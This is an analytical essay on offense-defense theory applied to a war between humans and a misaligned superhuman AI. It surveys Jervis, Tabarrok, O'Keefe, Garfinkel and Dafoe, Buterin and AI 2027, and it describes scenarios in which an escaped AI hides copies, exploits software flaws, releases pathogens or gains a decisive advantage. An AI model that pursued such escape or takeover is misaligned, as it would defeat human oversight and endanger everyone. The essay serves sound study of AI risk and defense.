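# Offense and defense when the adversary is a misaligned superhuman AI

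## What the offense-defense balance measures

The offense-defense balance is a concept from international relations that compares the difficulty of attacking with the difficulty of defending. Offense has the advantage when a given amount of effort achieves more in attack than in defense. Political scientists have used the concept to explain why some periods saw quick wars of conquest and others saw long stalemates. They have also applied it to alliances, arms races and nuclear strategy.

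Writers on AI risk have applied the concept of the offense-defense balance to an unprecedented kind of war, between humans and an AI system that is both misaligned and superhuman. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. A conflict could start even if the AI is not hostile, because people who try to correct it or switch it off would be in the way of those goals. A superhuman AI outperforms the best humans at most of the tasks that matter in a conflict, including planning, persuasion, breaking into computers and designing weapons. Some of the concept's assumptions fit this conflict poorly, because it was developed for states, which are much more like each other than like a machine.

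### Jervis and the security dilemma

Most later work starts from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, in which the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why states that would all be content with peace still arm against each other. In the security dilemma, no authority enforces agreements between states, so each has to protect itself, and many of the ways it can do so make its neighbours less safe. In one of Jervis's examples, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep the shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off any rival's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

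According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones, and on whether offense or defense has the advantage. If states can tell the difference, a country can fortify itself without frightening others. By his definition, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

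Jervis then split the advantage into two questions, one about spending and one about timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer shapes arms races. If fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of attack, a state can match a rival's extra 100 million dollars with 50 million, any further response is smaller still, and the race eventually stops. The second question is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow. This matters in a crisis because, when striking first is better, each side has a reason to attack merely because it fears that the other is about to.

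Leaders can badly misjudge the offense-defense balance. Bismarck's wars had been quick, cheap and decisive, and before 1914 most European governments expected the next war to be the same. Both sides thought whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. But trenches and machine guns gave defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis remarks that if governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

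### A ratio of costs

Twenty years after Jervis, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) turned "easier" into a quantity by defining the balance as the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The higher this ratio, the greater the advantage of defense.

Suppose an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to win. If the defender has spent 10 units, the attacker needs 30, so an attacker with 10 or even 25 units fails. An attacker with ten times the defender's resources has 100 units and can win with 70 left over. The defender loses even though the balance favors defense, because the attacker's advantage in resources is greater than the defender's advantage in cost. The 3 to 1 ratio resembles a rule of thumb for ground war, that an invading force needs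 to be three times the size of the defending one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) repeats that rule but cautions that it does not always hold. The rule compares the sizes of forces, whereas the ratio here compares costs.

The offense-defense ratio is how much an attacker must invest to win for each unit the defender invests. It is separate from relative power, which is how much each side has available to invest, so an attacker with enough resources can win even when the ratio is high. At a ratio of 3, an attacker needs 30 units to beat 10 and 30,000 to beat 10,000, though in practice the ratio can change as both sides invest more.

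Skill is separate too. Two armies with the same budget and the same weapons can get very different results out of them. To keep this out of the ratio, one has to set the ratio as if both sides used their forces equally well, and then count any difference in competence on its own. A little notation helps. Let A be the attacker's resources, D the defender's, r the cost ratio, and s a multiplier for skill, so that s = 4 means that the attacker gets four times as much out of each unit as the defender does. The attack succeeds when

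s × A / D > r.

With r fixed at 3, so that defense has the same clear advantage in every row, the result still varies:

| Attacker's resources relative to defender's (A / D) | Skill multiplier (s) | Product | Attack at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | fails |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | succeeds |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | succeeds |
| 1/100 | 4 | 0.04 | fails |
| 1/100 | 400 | 4 | succeeds |

The formula greatly simplifies war, and nobody has measured s for any AI system, but it helps identify where people disagree. A superhuman AI is frightening as an opponent mostly because of its skill and the power that skill can bring it. An AI that had just escaped its operators' control might command very little at first, perhaps some rented computers and stolen money, and would sit in one of the bottom two rows. But a skilled actor can acquire money, computers and human helpers, so a large s can raise A over time.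 Showing that defense has the advantage in, say, computer security establishes something about r, but whether the humans win also depends on the other three variables.

### Where balance ends and skill begins

The offense-defense balance is harder to separate from power and skill in practice than in theory. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001), a survey of the dispute by an editor sympathetic to the theory, reports that critics accused Glaser and Kaufmann of mixing the balance up with power and skill. The same critics objected that the definition ignores interaction effects, in which what one side's forces can do depends on how the other side uses its own.

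An AI opponent makes the first complaint harder to dismiss. Suppose the AI designs a weapon that gets past every existing defense. If both sides can build it, attacking takes fewer resources for both, and r has fallen. If only the AI can build or understand it, r for the technology both sides share has not changed, and the weapon is part of the AI's lead. Between states, this difference tends to fade because rivals copy each other's weapons, but it might persist when one side cannot understand the other's engineering.

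A related problem arises from the instruction to assume that both sides do as well as they can, because a superhuman AI's best may be far better than anything its opponents could manage. If the ratio r already includes that superior play, adding skill separately counts it twice. It is safer to hold both sides to the same standard of competence when setting r and to count everything the AI does beyond that standard under s.

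The capability gap is how far the AI's ability exceeds that of its opponents. It is useful to distinguish three sizes of gap, and the example gives each a rough meaning.

- **Near parity.** The AI is better than the best humans at most of the relevant tasks, but not by much. In the example s is below 3, so between evenly funded sides the defender's advantage still settles the matter.
- **Clear superiority.** The AI beats human opponents at equal resources even when it has to attack into a defender's advantage. People can still work out afterwards what it did, and a large enough lead in resources can still save them.
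- **Overwhelming superiority.** The multiplier runs to hundreds or more. A human lead in resources of a hundred to one no longer protects anyone, and people may not recognise an attack while it is going on.

An AI's advantage over humans can vary by task. It could be far better than humans at finding flaws in software but only about as good, or worse, at anything that requires moving heavy objects. Arguments that assume a single number for "how smart the AI is" leave out this variation, yet the outcome of a conflict can depend heavily on whether the AI could do without the tasks where its advantage is small.

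### A pair of opponents and an objective

The offense-defense balance is specific to a pair of opponents and what they are fighting over, so it can vary within a single era. Jervis's examples show this. In 1914 the armies of Europe were under strong pressure to strike first. The navies of the same states, meanwhile, prepared to defend themselves, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications had made it hopeless to attack a fleet in harbour. The two opponents in a pair can also face different prospects. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, pointed out that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

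The balance also depends on the kind of fighting. Lohn notes that defense has historically had the advantage in general military settings, and that people commonly believe offense has it in cyberattacks, though there is no consensus. His review collects nine arguments for each side of the cyber question.

A conflict with an AI therefore has no single r. The AI might be trying to copy itself onto computers that nobody monitors, steal money, shut down a power grid, kill most people, or take lasting control of every government. Each goal requires different resources and faces different defenders, so evidence about one is of little use for judging another. For example, knowing that banks can protect their accounts doesn't help much in predicting whether people could stop a pathogen or whether an AI could manipulate a cabinet. A claim about "the" balance between humans and AI usually concerns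 only one of these goals, and it is worth finding out which.

Destructiveness is separate from the offense-defense balance, so a count of war deaths does not show whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Bismarck's wars favoured the attacker and ended quickly, with relatively little bloodshed. The First World War favoured the defender and killed on an enormous scale because neither side could break through.

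States, however, usually want to keep what they fight for, such as farmland or a population, and this somewhat limits their use of very destructive weapons for conquest. An AI whose goals required neither would not face that limit, and a weapon useless for taking territory could be sufficient for it. Destructiveness is irrelevant in the original definition, but it can matter when the attacker has a different objective.

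### Other meanings of the phrase

Much of the writing on AI and security uses "offense-defense balance" to mean other things, several of which Lohn lists. It can mean the likelihood of conflict, which was Jervis's concern, or the amounts that attackers and defenders actually spend, although cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by as much as six orders of magnitude. It can also mean the extent of the damage, or the ability to coerce a rival by threatening vulnerable targets without striking them. Some people use it to mean inconvenience. Lohn attributes having to remember thirty passwords, for example, to a balance that favors offense more than anyone would like.

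A greater offensive advantage may not make the world more dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and then decide whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defense has a strong advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, welfare follows a U shape, falling to a low point somewhere in the middle and then rising again. So even among states, knowing which way the balance has moved is not enough to tell whether anyone is worse off.

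Writers on AI policy often use "offense-defense balance" in another sense, which is easy to mistake for the one that matters here. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately replace the two opponents with society as a whole. They ask whether releasing an AI system will do more to threaten society or to protect it, and they sort the factors involved, such as who has access to the system and how easily users can modify it. They suggest that harmful applications are often easier to develop and deploy than protective ones. This analysis treats AI as a tool that people use. Even if AI helps criminals more than their victims, it would take further argument to show how AI would fare as an adversary in its own right.

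### Doubts about measurement

Scholars have argued for decades over whether the balance explains as much as theorists claim. By the time of Lynn-Jones's survey, supporters were treating offense-defense theory as an established part of the field, while critics wrote as though it were dead or dying. Jack Levy had objected to the early definitions in 1984. Others complained that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones, that states misjudge the balance, or that defense always has the advantage, in which case the balance explains very little. Lynn-Jones records that at a conference in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued for giving up on the theory because it had so little empirical support.

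Stephen Van Evera, a leading proponent of offense-defense theory, treated the balance as equivalent to the feasibility of conquest and included technology, military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy among its causes. Critics replied that a balance this broad is impossible to measure, and that the theory's main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, becomes true by definition. The same circularity can arise when the concept is applied to AI. If "offense has the advantage" just means that the AI would win, it cannot also explain why the AI would win.

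In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons to challenge the conventional view that some of these innovations favoured attack and others defense. He concluded that technology can occasionally favour one or the other, but that leaders' beliefs about the technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

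In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) called the concept "radically underdeveloped theoretically" and offered a replacement for the orthodox version. In his theory, the balance depends mainly on choices of strategy and tactics, rather than on technology as in the orthodox version. He tested both and reports that his did better. His later book extended the argument to victory and defeat in land war. According to a review of the book, *Military Power* (2005), Biddle holds that how commanders use their forces matters as much as the size of those forces and the sophistication of their equipment.

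The theory still has defenders. Glaser and Kaufmann argued that critics had exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Blagden (2021) argues in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that rivalry between states becomes military conflict only under certain conditions, which depend on the dominant military technology and the geography in which states would use it. Lynn-Jones found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but he recommended giving up the search for a single definition and accepting a family of theories about different balances, whether global, regional or between pairs of states. Lohn similarly doubts that defining a single balance for cyber conflict is feasible or even desirable.

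Some of these doubts matter more than others for a war with an AI. Lieber's conclusion is about whether beliefs about the balance cause wars, so it leaves open who would win. Biddle's work is more relevant. If skilful use of forces matters as much as the forces themselves, a side with far greater skill has a very large advantage, even where technology seems to favour its opponent. His evidence comes from human armies, which presumably differ in skill far less than humans and a superhuman AI would, so applying it to an AI is a long extrapolation, though one that favours the AI.

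### Who attacks and who defends

In most wars it is fairly clear who is trying to take what from whom, but in a war between humans and a misaligned AI, both sides would have to attack and defend. Humans hold the territory, governments, armies, factories and power stations, and an AI that wanted control of the world would have to take them. In that contest the AI is the attacker, so an advantage for defense helps the humans.

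But the AI also has to protect the chips it runs on and the buildings that supply them with electricity and cooling. When people try to find its copies and shut them down, they are the attackers, and the same general advantage for defense now helps the AI. Suppose humans must use 3 units of resources to root out each unit that the AI has put into hiding and guarding itself. Governments with a thousand times the AI's resources have more than enough to do that, provided they know to look for it. If they discover the AI only after it has grown to half their size, they won't have enough.

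Jervis noticed that in ordinary war, when an army can put up effective defenses quickly, an attacker may be able to keep what he seized in his first advance. This is why Britain and France found it so hard to push the Germans out of France after 1914. Similarly, an AI that took over data centres by surprise might find them easier to hold than they had been to capture. That would depend on details that have no counterpart in trench warfare, such as whether the owners can cut the power from outside.

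A more exposed AI would also have to act sooner. Jervis contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the Channel, could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. An AI confined to one building whose staff could switch it off would be in Austria's position. An AI with copies in many countries would be closer to Britain's, though it would still depend on power plants and chip factories that people operate. Until it had replacements for those people, an attack that brought down the human economy would also cut off its own supplies.

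## The view that attack and defense rise together

The most hopeful way to apply offense-defense theory to AI starts from the fact that both sides of a conflict usually get new technology. Whatever lets an AI attack with fewer resources should also let people defend with fewer, so the cost ratio r would stay roughly the same. Supporters of this view can point to several centuries in which weapons changed enormously and attackers still did not overwhelm every defender.

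### Six centuries of war deaths

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, made the historical case for this view with a graph of the share of people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varied widely from year to year, but he saw almost no long-run trend. He asked how any theory of the offense-defense balance could explain why the rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, with tanks and aircraft. Technology improved fairly steadily over the period while deaths rose and fell in cycles, so he doubted that technology explained the changes in the death rate.

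His more recent examples come from computing and biology. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s. Someone who heard in 1970 that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced would probably have predicted disaster for computer security. Viruses and ransomware persist, but they have not grown to threaten a large share of the online economy. American military spending on cybersecurity rose by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the economy and its online share. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, and Tabarrok found no noticeable change in how often biological attacks happen or how much harm they do.

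The biological example is the weakest. Sequencing only reads DNA, but an attacker has to make a pathogen, keep it alive and spread it. Biological attacks are also so rare that the danger could grow for decades before it showed up in the record of attacks. The history of computer security is more relevant, but it mostly predates AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws on their own.

Tabarrok concluded that anyone who predicts AI will radically shift the balance carries the burden of proof, because earlier revolutions did not shift it radically. He allowed that AI might cross some threshold that earlier technologies never reached, or might be unlike them, but he wanted a lot of evidence for either claim.

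### Why the balance might hold

Tabarrok also suggested, in an explanation he called underdeveloped, that every attacker has something to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes invasion easier leaves each state both more able to invade and more vulnerable to invasion, so the balance of power between states may hardly change. A misaligned AI would also have to protect its own hardware.

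Tabarrok later argued that people who forecast the effects of weapons often forget that others will adapt. Many people made the same mistake in the early 2000s, when they predicted that civilisation would collapse as oil ran short. They extrapolated the rising price of oil but forgot that high prices would lead people to find new sources and substitutes. Similarly, accurate rifles let an assassin shoot a president from half a kilometre away instead of getting close to him in a theatre. Many more presidents might have died if their guards had changed nothing, but the guards bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass.

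Suppose $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will buy any countermeasure that works and costs less than the ships it would otherwise lose. The drones therefore cost the navy either the lost ships or the cheapest effective defense, whichever is less. Owners can afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets, so a shift toward offense prompts spending on defense that partly offsets it.

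The argument depends on there being an effective defense that the defender can afford. Nobody could afford a defense that cost twice the world's annual output, even though saving humanity would be worth that price. Critics made the related complaint that Tabarrok had assumed countermeasures stay cheap as weapons improve, which was the point in dispute.

Adaptation also takes time. Foxes and rabbits can live together indefinitely because each population adjusts to the other, but a change too sudden for one of them to adjust to can wipe it out locally. Presidential guards had decades to adapt to better guns, and several assassinations to learn from. An AI that designed a weapon in a few weeks and used it without warning would give defenders neither that much time nor earlier attacks to learn from.

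### Four reasons for doubt

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI law and policy, credited Tabarrok with testing a claim that people usually judge by intuition. He still did not find the history very reassuring, for four reasons.

Deaths in war do not measure the offense-defense balance, as the long stalemate after 1914 showed. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, war is likely when offense has a large advantage but tends to be small and quick, while an intermediate advantage brings larger wars. The death rate could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed a lot.

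O'Keefe suggested looking at territory instead, since some theorists expect easy conquest to leave fewer states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land. He is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. Territory is a rough measure too, because roads, writing and bureaucracy also help states grow, but the share held by the largest powers has clearly changed greatly.

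He also argued that an AI might need only a brief advantage. History has many examples of states that destroyed or permanently subdued their neighbours. It did not help the victims that the conqueror later had to defend itself against somebody else. An attacker that expects its advantage to fade also has a reason to act quickly. Averages over six centuries cannot rule out a period of a few years in which one side could win permanently.

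O'Keefe's third reason challenges Tabarrok's explanation that states look for defenses against their own inventions because they expect rivals to copy them. An AI might not need such defenses, because people have weaknesses it does not share. O'Keefe's crude example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to live in sealed environments at enormous expense, and most would probably die, while the AI would lose little if it no longer needed human workers. An AI could also prevent people from copying its weapons by keeping them secret, basing them on science people cannot understand, designing them so that people cannot operate them, or winning before anyone has time to copy them.

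This is the most damaging of the four, because Tabarrok's account gives much less reason to expect stability once the fear of being copied is gone. But even an AI with nothing to fear from its own weapons would have to guard its hardware against bombs and power cuts.

The fourth reason was that the worst wars seemed to be getting deadlier. O'Keefe read the graph as showing that no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, and that several did in each century afterwards. No war was comparable to the Thirty Years' War for about 300 years, and then the twentieth century had two. O'Keefe cared about these extremes because many people who worry about AI consider the death of everyone far worse than the death of half. He added that past wars had killed barely 1 percent of humanity, so the trend alone was no reason to expect extinction.

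A commenter objected that a few enormous wars dominate the record, so a slight rise among the worst cases is too little to establish a trend. For the same reason, the absence of a large war since 1945 does not establish a trend toward peace. O'Keefe later replied that this objection had moved him significantly away from his fourth reason. But the objection also weakens Tabarrok's case, because a record too erratic to show that wars are getting worse is also weak evidence that nothing has changed.

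### When both sides invest more

So far r has been a fixed number, however much each side spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) dropped this assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and asked what happens to the balance when both sides spend more.

If a country builds a wall along only half its border, an attacker can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall much more than twice as useful. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

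In their model of an invasion, the defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly along the border, while the attacker masses its forces at a few points. They illustrate it with ten possible points of attack. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker loses two units for every unit of defenders it overcomes. Their formula gives these results when the two armies are the same size:

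| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

With one unit each, the attacker sends everything to a single point, loses 0.2 units to the few defenders there, and gets 0.8 through. With five units each, every point has enough defenders to stop the largest force that can attack it. Equal growth in both forces helps the attacker at first and then the defender, even though both sides' weapons and skill stay the same.

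Garfinkel and Dafoe identified four conditions that are together enough to expect this pattern: a fully defended point is safe, the defender will eventually have the resources to defend every point fully, the attacker can find gaps before then, and an attack that fails at every point fails altogether.

Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile. On average, ten missiles then produce one hit, a hundred produce ten, and a thousand produce a hundred. To stop a larger share of a bigger attack, the defender would have to fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. More spending on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. Drone swarms might be different, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn,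 but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

They expect AI to make these effects more important, since an extra copy of a program costs little to run. But they left attacks with pathogens, and attacks that trick people into giving up access, for future work. A misaligned AI might rely on either, so their results do not establish a general rule that defense wins in the end.

### A hundred software flaws

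Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in hacking, where attackers look for software flaws that the developers have not discovered. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other. On average, the attacker finds 100x flaws, and the defender finds and fixes a fraction x of those, which leaves the attacker 100x(1 − x) to use.

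Now add 10 flaws of a kind that only the AI can see, and suppose that it finds all of them.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (x) | Usable flaws out of the original 100 | Usable flaws with 10 more that only the AI can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

The middle column supports the optimists. As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker does better until each side finds half of them, and worse after that. A thorough enough defender can withstand even a far more skilled attacker, because the attacker can exploit only the flaws the defender has missed. If people find 99 of 100 flaws, an AI that finds all 100 has only one to use.

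The last column shows why a superhuman AI could be an exception. Even if human defenders raise x to 1, the AI will still have ten ways in. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the defender can no longer cover every point. Nobody knows how many flaws of this kind real systems contain. Defenders might learn to recognise them after the first attacks, but only if they notice the attacks and work out how they were done.

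For simplicity, the model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If they used similar tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender, who could then fix more of the flaws the attacker had found. An AI that searches in ways people do not understand would have less overlap with them, and the ten flaws that only it can see are an extreme case. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. In the long run, defense gains a decisive advantage only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

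### Speeding up defense

If growth eventually favours the defender, one strategy is to reach that stage sooner. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version of this strategy in *d/acc* (2025), which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones, without giving more power to a central authority.

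Buterin thinks these aims belong together. In his view, free societies do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes charge and never leaves. He also thinks central authorities can be a source of risk, and cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid was airborne.

He imagines an outbreak in 2042. Pocket devices can detect the new virus within a day of its sequencing, and good ventilation has already reduced its spread. About 60 percent of people wear masks when their device beeps and stay home when they test positive. As a result, each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak dies away.

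Defenders might have a head start in building such things. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. Falling costs let more people build systems of a given ability, but they also let the biggest spenders build better ones. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first and could use it for protection before it spreads, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour offense so heavily that having better models would not be enough. Their argument also works better against human criminals than against a misaligned AI, because the first system with the dangerous capability could itself be misaligned.

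The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. If AI reaches human level in three years and superintelligence in another three, people will have to slow down dangerous things as well as build good ones faster. He answered in *d/acc* with two proposals, the milder of which is legal liability for harm. This liability could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give every company with a laboratory or a data centre a reason to secure it.

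If that proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. For instance, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued use every week. He thinks one year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. So he does not rely on faster innovation alone, at least if superintelligence is close.

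### When a better defense makes things worse

An essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that innovation alone does not make defense dominant. Each pair of opponents has its own balance between offense and defense, so a stronger defense in one conflict can weaken the defender in another. The essay illustrates this with three invented countries.

Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's land, so r is 3. Countryland is badly exposed, so Nationplace could seize half of its land for a sixth of what Countryland spends on defense, and r is 1/6 when Nationplace attacks. The product of the two values is 1/2. Because this is below 1, both countries do comparatively better by attacking, and each has some reason to strike first.

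Countryland then builds huge walls on all its borders. Nationplace now has to match Countryland's spending to win, so its r rises from 1/6 to 1 and the product rises from 1/2 to 3. Both countries have less reason to attack. But a third country, Stateground, has secret biological weapons that it has never used on Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, and the balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1/50. The geometric mean of 3 and 1/50 is about 1/4, so the walls, though purely defensive, have made the region as a whole more favourable to attack.

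The example is contrived, but it has real counterparts, such as missile defenses, which the essay says can be destabilising. The essay concludes that peace depends more on diplomacy and institutions than on inventions, though it still supports careful work on defensive technology. Against a misaligned AI, the worst case may matter more than the average across conflicts. The essay also raises the possibility that a rogue AI could exploit any single conflict in which offense has the advantage. If so, excellent computer security would offer little protection against an AI that could use a pathogen instead.

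### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In July 2025, Buterin gave a fuller account of how defense might hold against a superhuman AI. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030. The weapons spread quietly to almost everyone, a chemical spray then triggers them, and drones kill most of the survivors. Kokotajlo (2025) republished the reply with his objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

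Buterin's main complaint was that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. Yet in the same scenario, people can cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

He estimated how much such measures could reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warnings that send infected people home by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that each patient would have passed to 18 others would then pass to only one, and any further reduction would make the outbreak shrink. These figures are guesses, and multiplying them is correct only if the measures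 do not overlap. They also concern spread from person to person, which matters less if an attacker can release a pathogen in many places at once.

Buterin expects defense to win eventually in computer security because developers will be able to use AI to find the flaws in their programs, or prove that certain flaws are absent, before release. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence that he got from an AI research tool. His better argument comes from the scenario itself, which has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If all of them together cannot write secure code for the most critical systems, superintelligence is much less powerful than Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine. A proof could even rule out some of the flaws that only an AI can see, but not flaws in parts of the system that it did not cover, such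 as the hardware.

He wants to counter manipulation with AI assistants that are loyal to their users and warn them when another system is trying to mislead them. Not everyone would need to get one in time, as long as politicians, officials and key engineers did.

Buterin acknowledged that this requires local police and defense forces that the hostile AI does not control, computer systems that it cannot disable at once, and enough independent sources of information that people still want to defend themselves. He argued that a good chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he did not promise a clean victory.

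Kokotajlo agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario, and that defense would have more room if AI progressed more slowly. But he distinguished surviving a surprise attack from winning a war. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, he argued, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones that the AI had built with the combined industry of the United States and China. He also doubted that anyone would have trustworthy defensive AI good enough to build these protections in time.

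They disagreed about methods too. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, since a powerful AI could take over any system built to hunt threats and turn it against people. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor is not feasible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, if defensive AI always keeps ahead. His point concerns timing, since people might be able to build a defense and still not do so until after the harm.

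Buterin himself accepts that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he linked this to how AI capability grows. If all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, a leader that starts out twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. If growth rates rise as systems become more capable, the lead widens. For example, if each system's growth rate is proportional to its capability, the same leader will be three times as capable as its rival by the time it has doubled its own capability, and eleven times as capable by the time it has grown tenfold. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies one side's computing power by a hundred and lets it find the next improvements before anyone else.

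## The view that a large capability gap decides the outcome

The opposing view starts from Buterin's worst case, in which one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Its proponents can accept that the cost ratio r favours defense, perhaps strongly. They think the ratio stops mattering once the skill multiplier s is large enough, just as a grandmaster can give up a queen at the start and still beat a beginner. It is hard to say how large s must be, and the arguments for this view depend on gaps of very different sizes.

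### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point of such a gap a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and whatever else matters that is large enough to take lasting control of the world against all opposition. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on the opposition. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Control may also be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every later attack.

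Most accounts of how anyone would get such a lead start with AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces this reasoning through the public statements of people who expect such a lead. Human researchers' abilities currently limit how fast AI improves. Once AI systems do most of the research, a small lead could widen in the way Buterin described, until nobody can catch up. The leader would then use the same research ability to develop pathogens, drone swarms, missile defenses and cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating.

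Many of the people Amadori and colleagues quote are thinking of a state and assume it will control its AI. Others expect the same lead but doubt that anyone will control the system that has it, in which case the advantage belongs to the AI. Many other experts expect AI to take over much human work without ever producing weapons that let one side prevail over all others.

*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, contains an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a gain that large would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

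Another participant objected that the team would not need to outproduce everybody, because it could steal what others had made. Christiano thought armed states were more likely to seize a dominant firm's property than the firm was to rob them and get away with it. But he agreed that a very fast rise in ability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

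The group also argued about the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One member suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already lost a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. Losing a few more cities might only have driven Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. The United States' huge lead in atomic weapons was probably not decisive while it had only a handful of them.

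### Weapons the weaker side cannot foresee

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the view furthest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They insist that they do not mean this as hyperbole (quoted in Zweibelson, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

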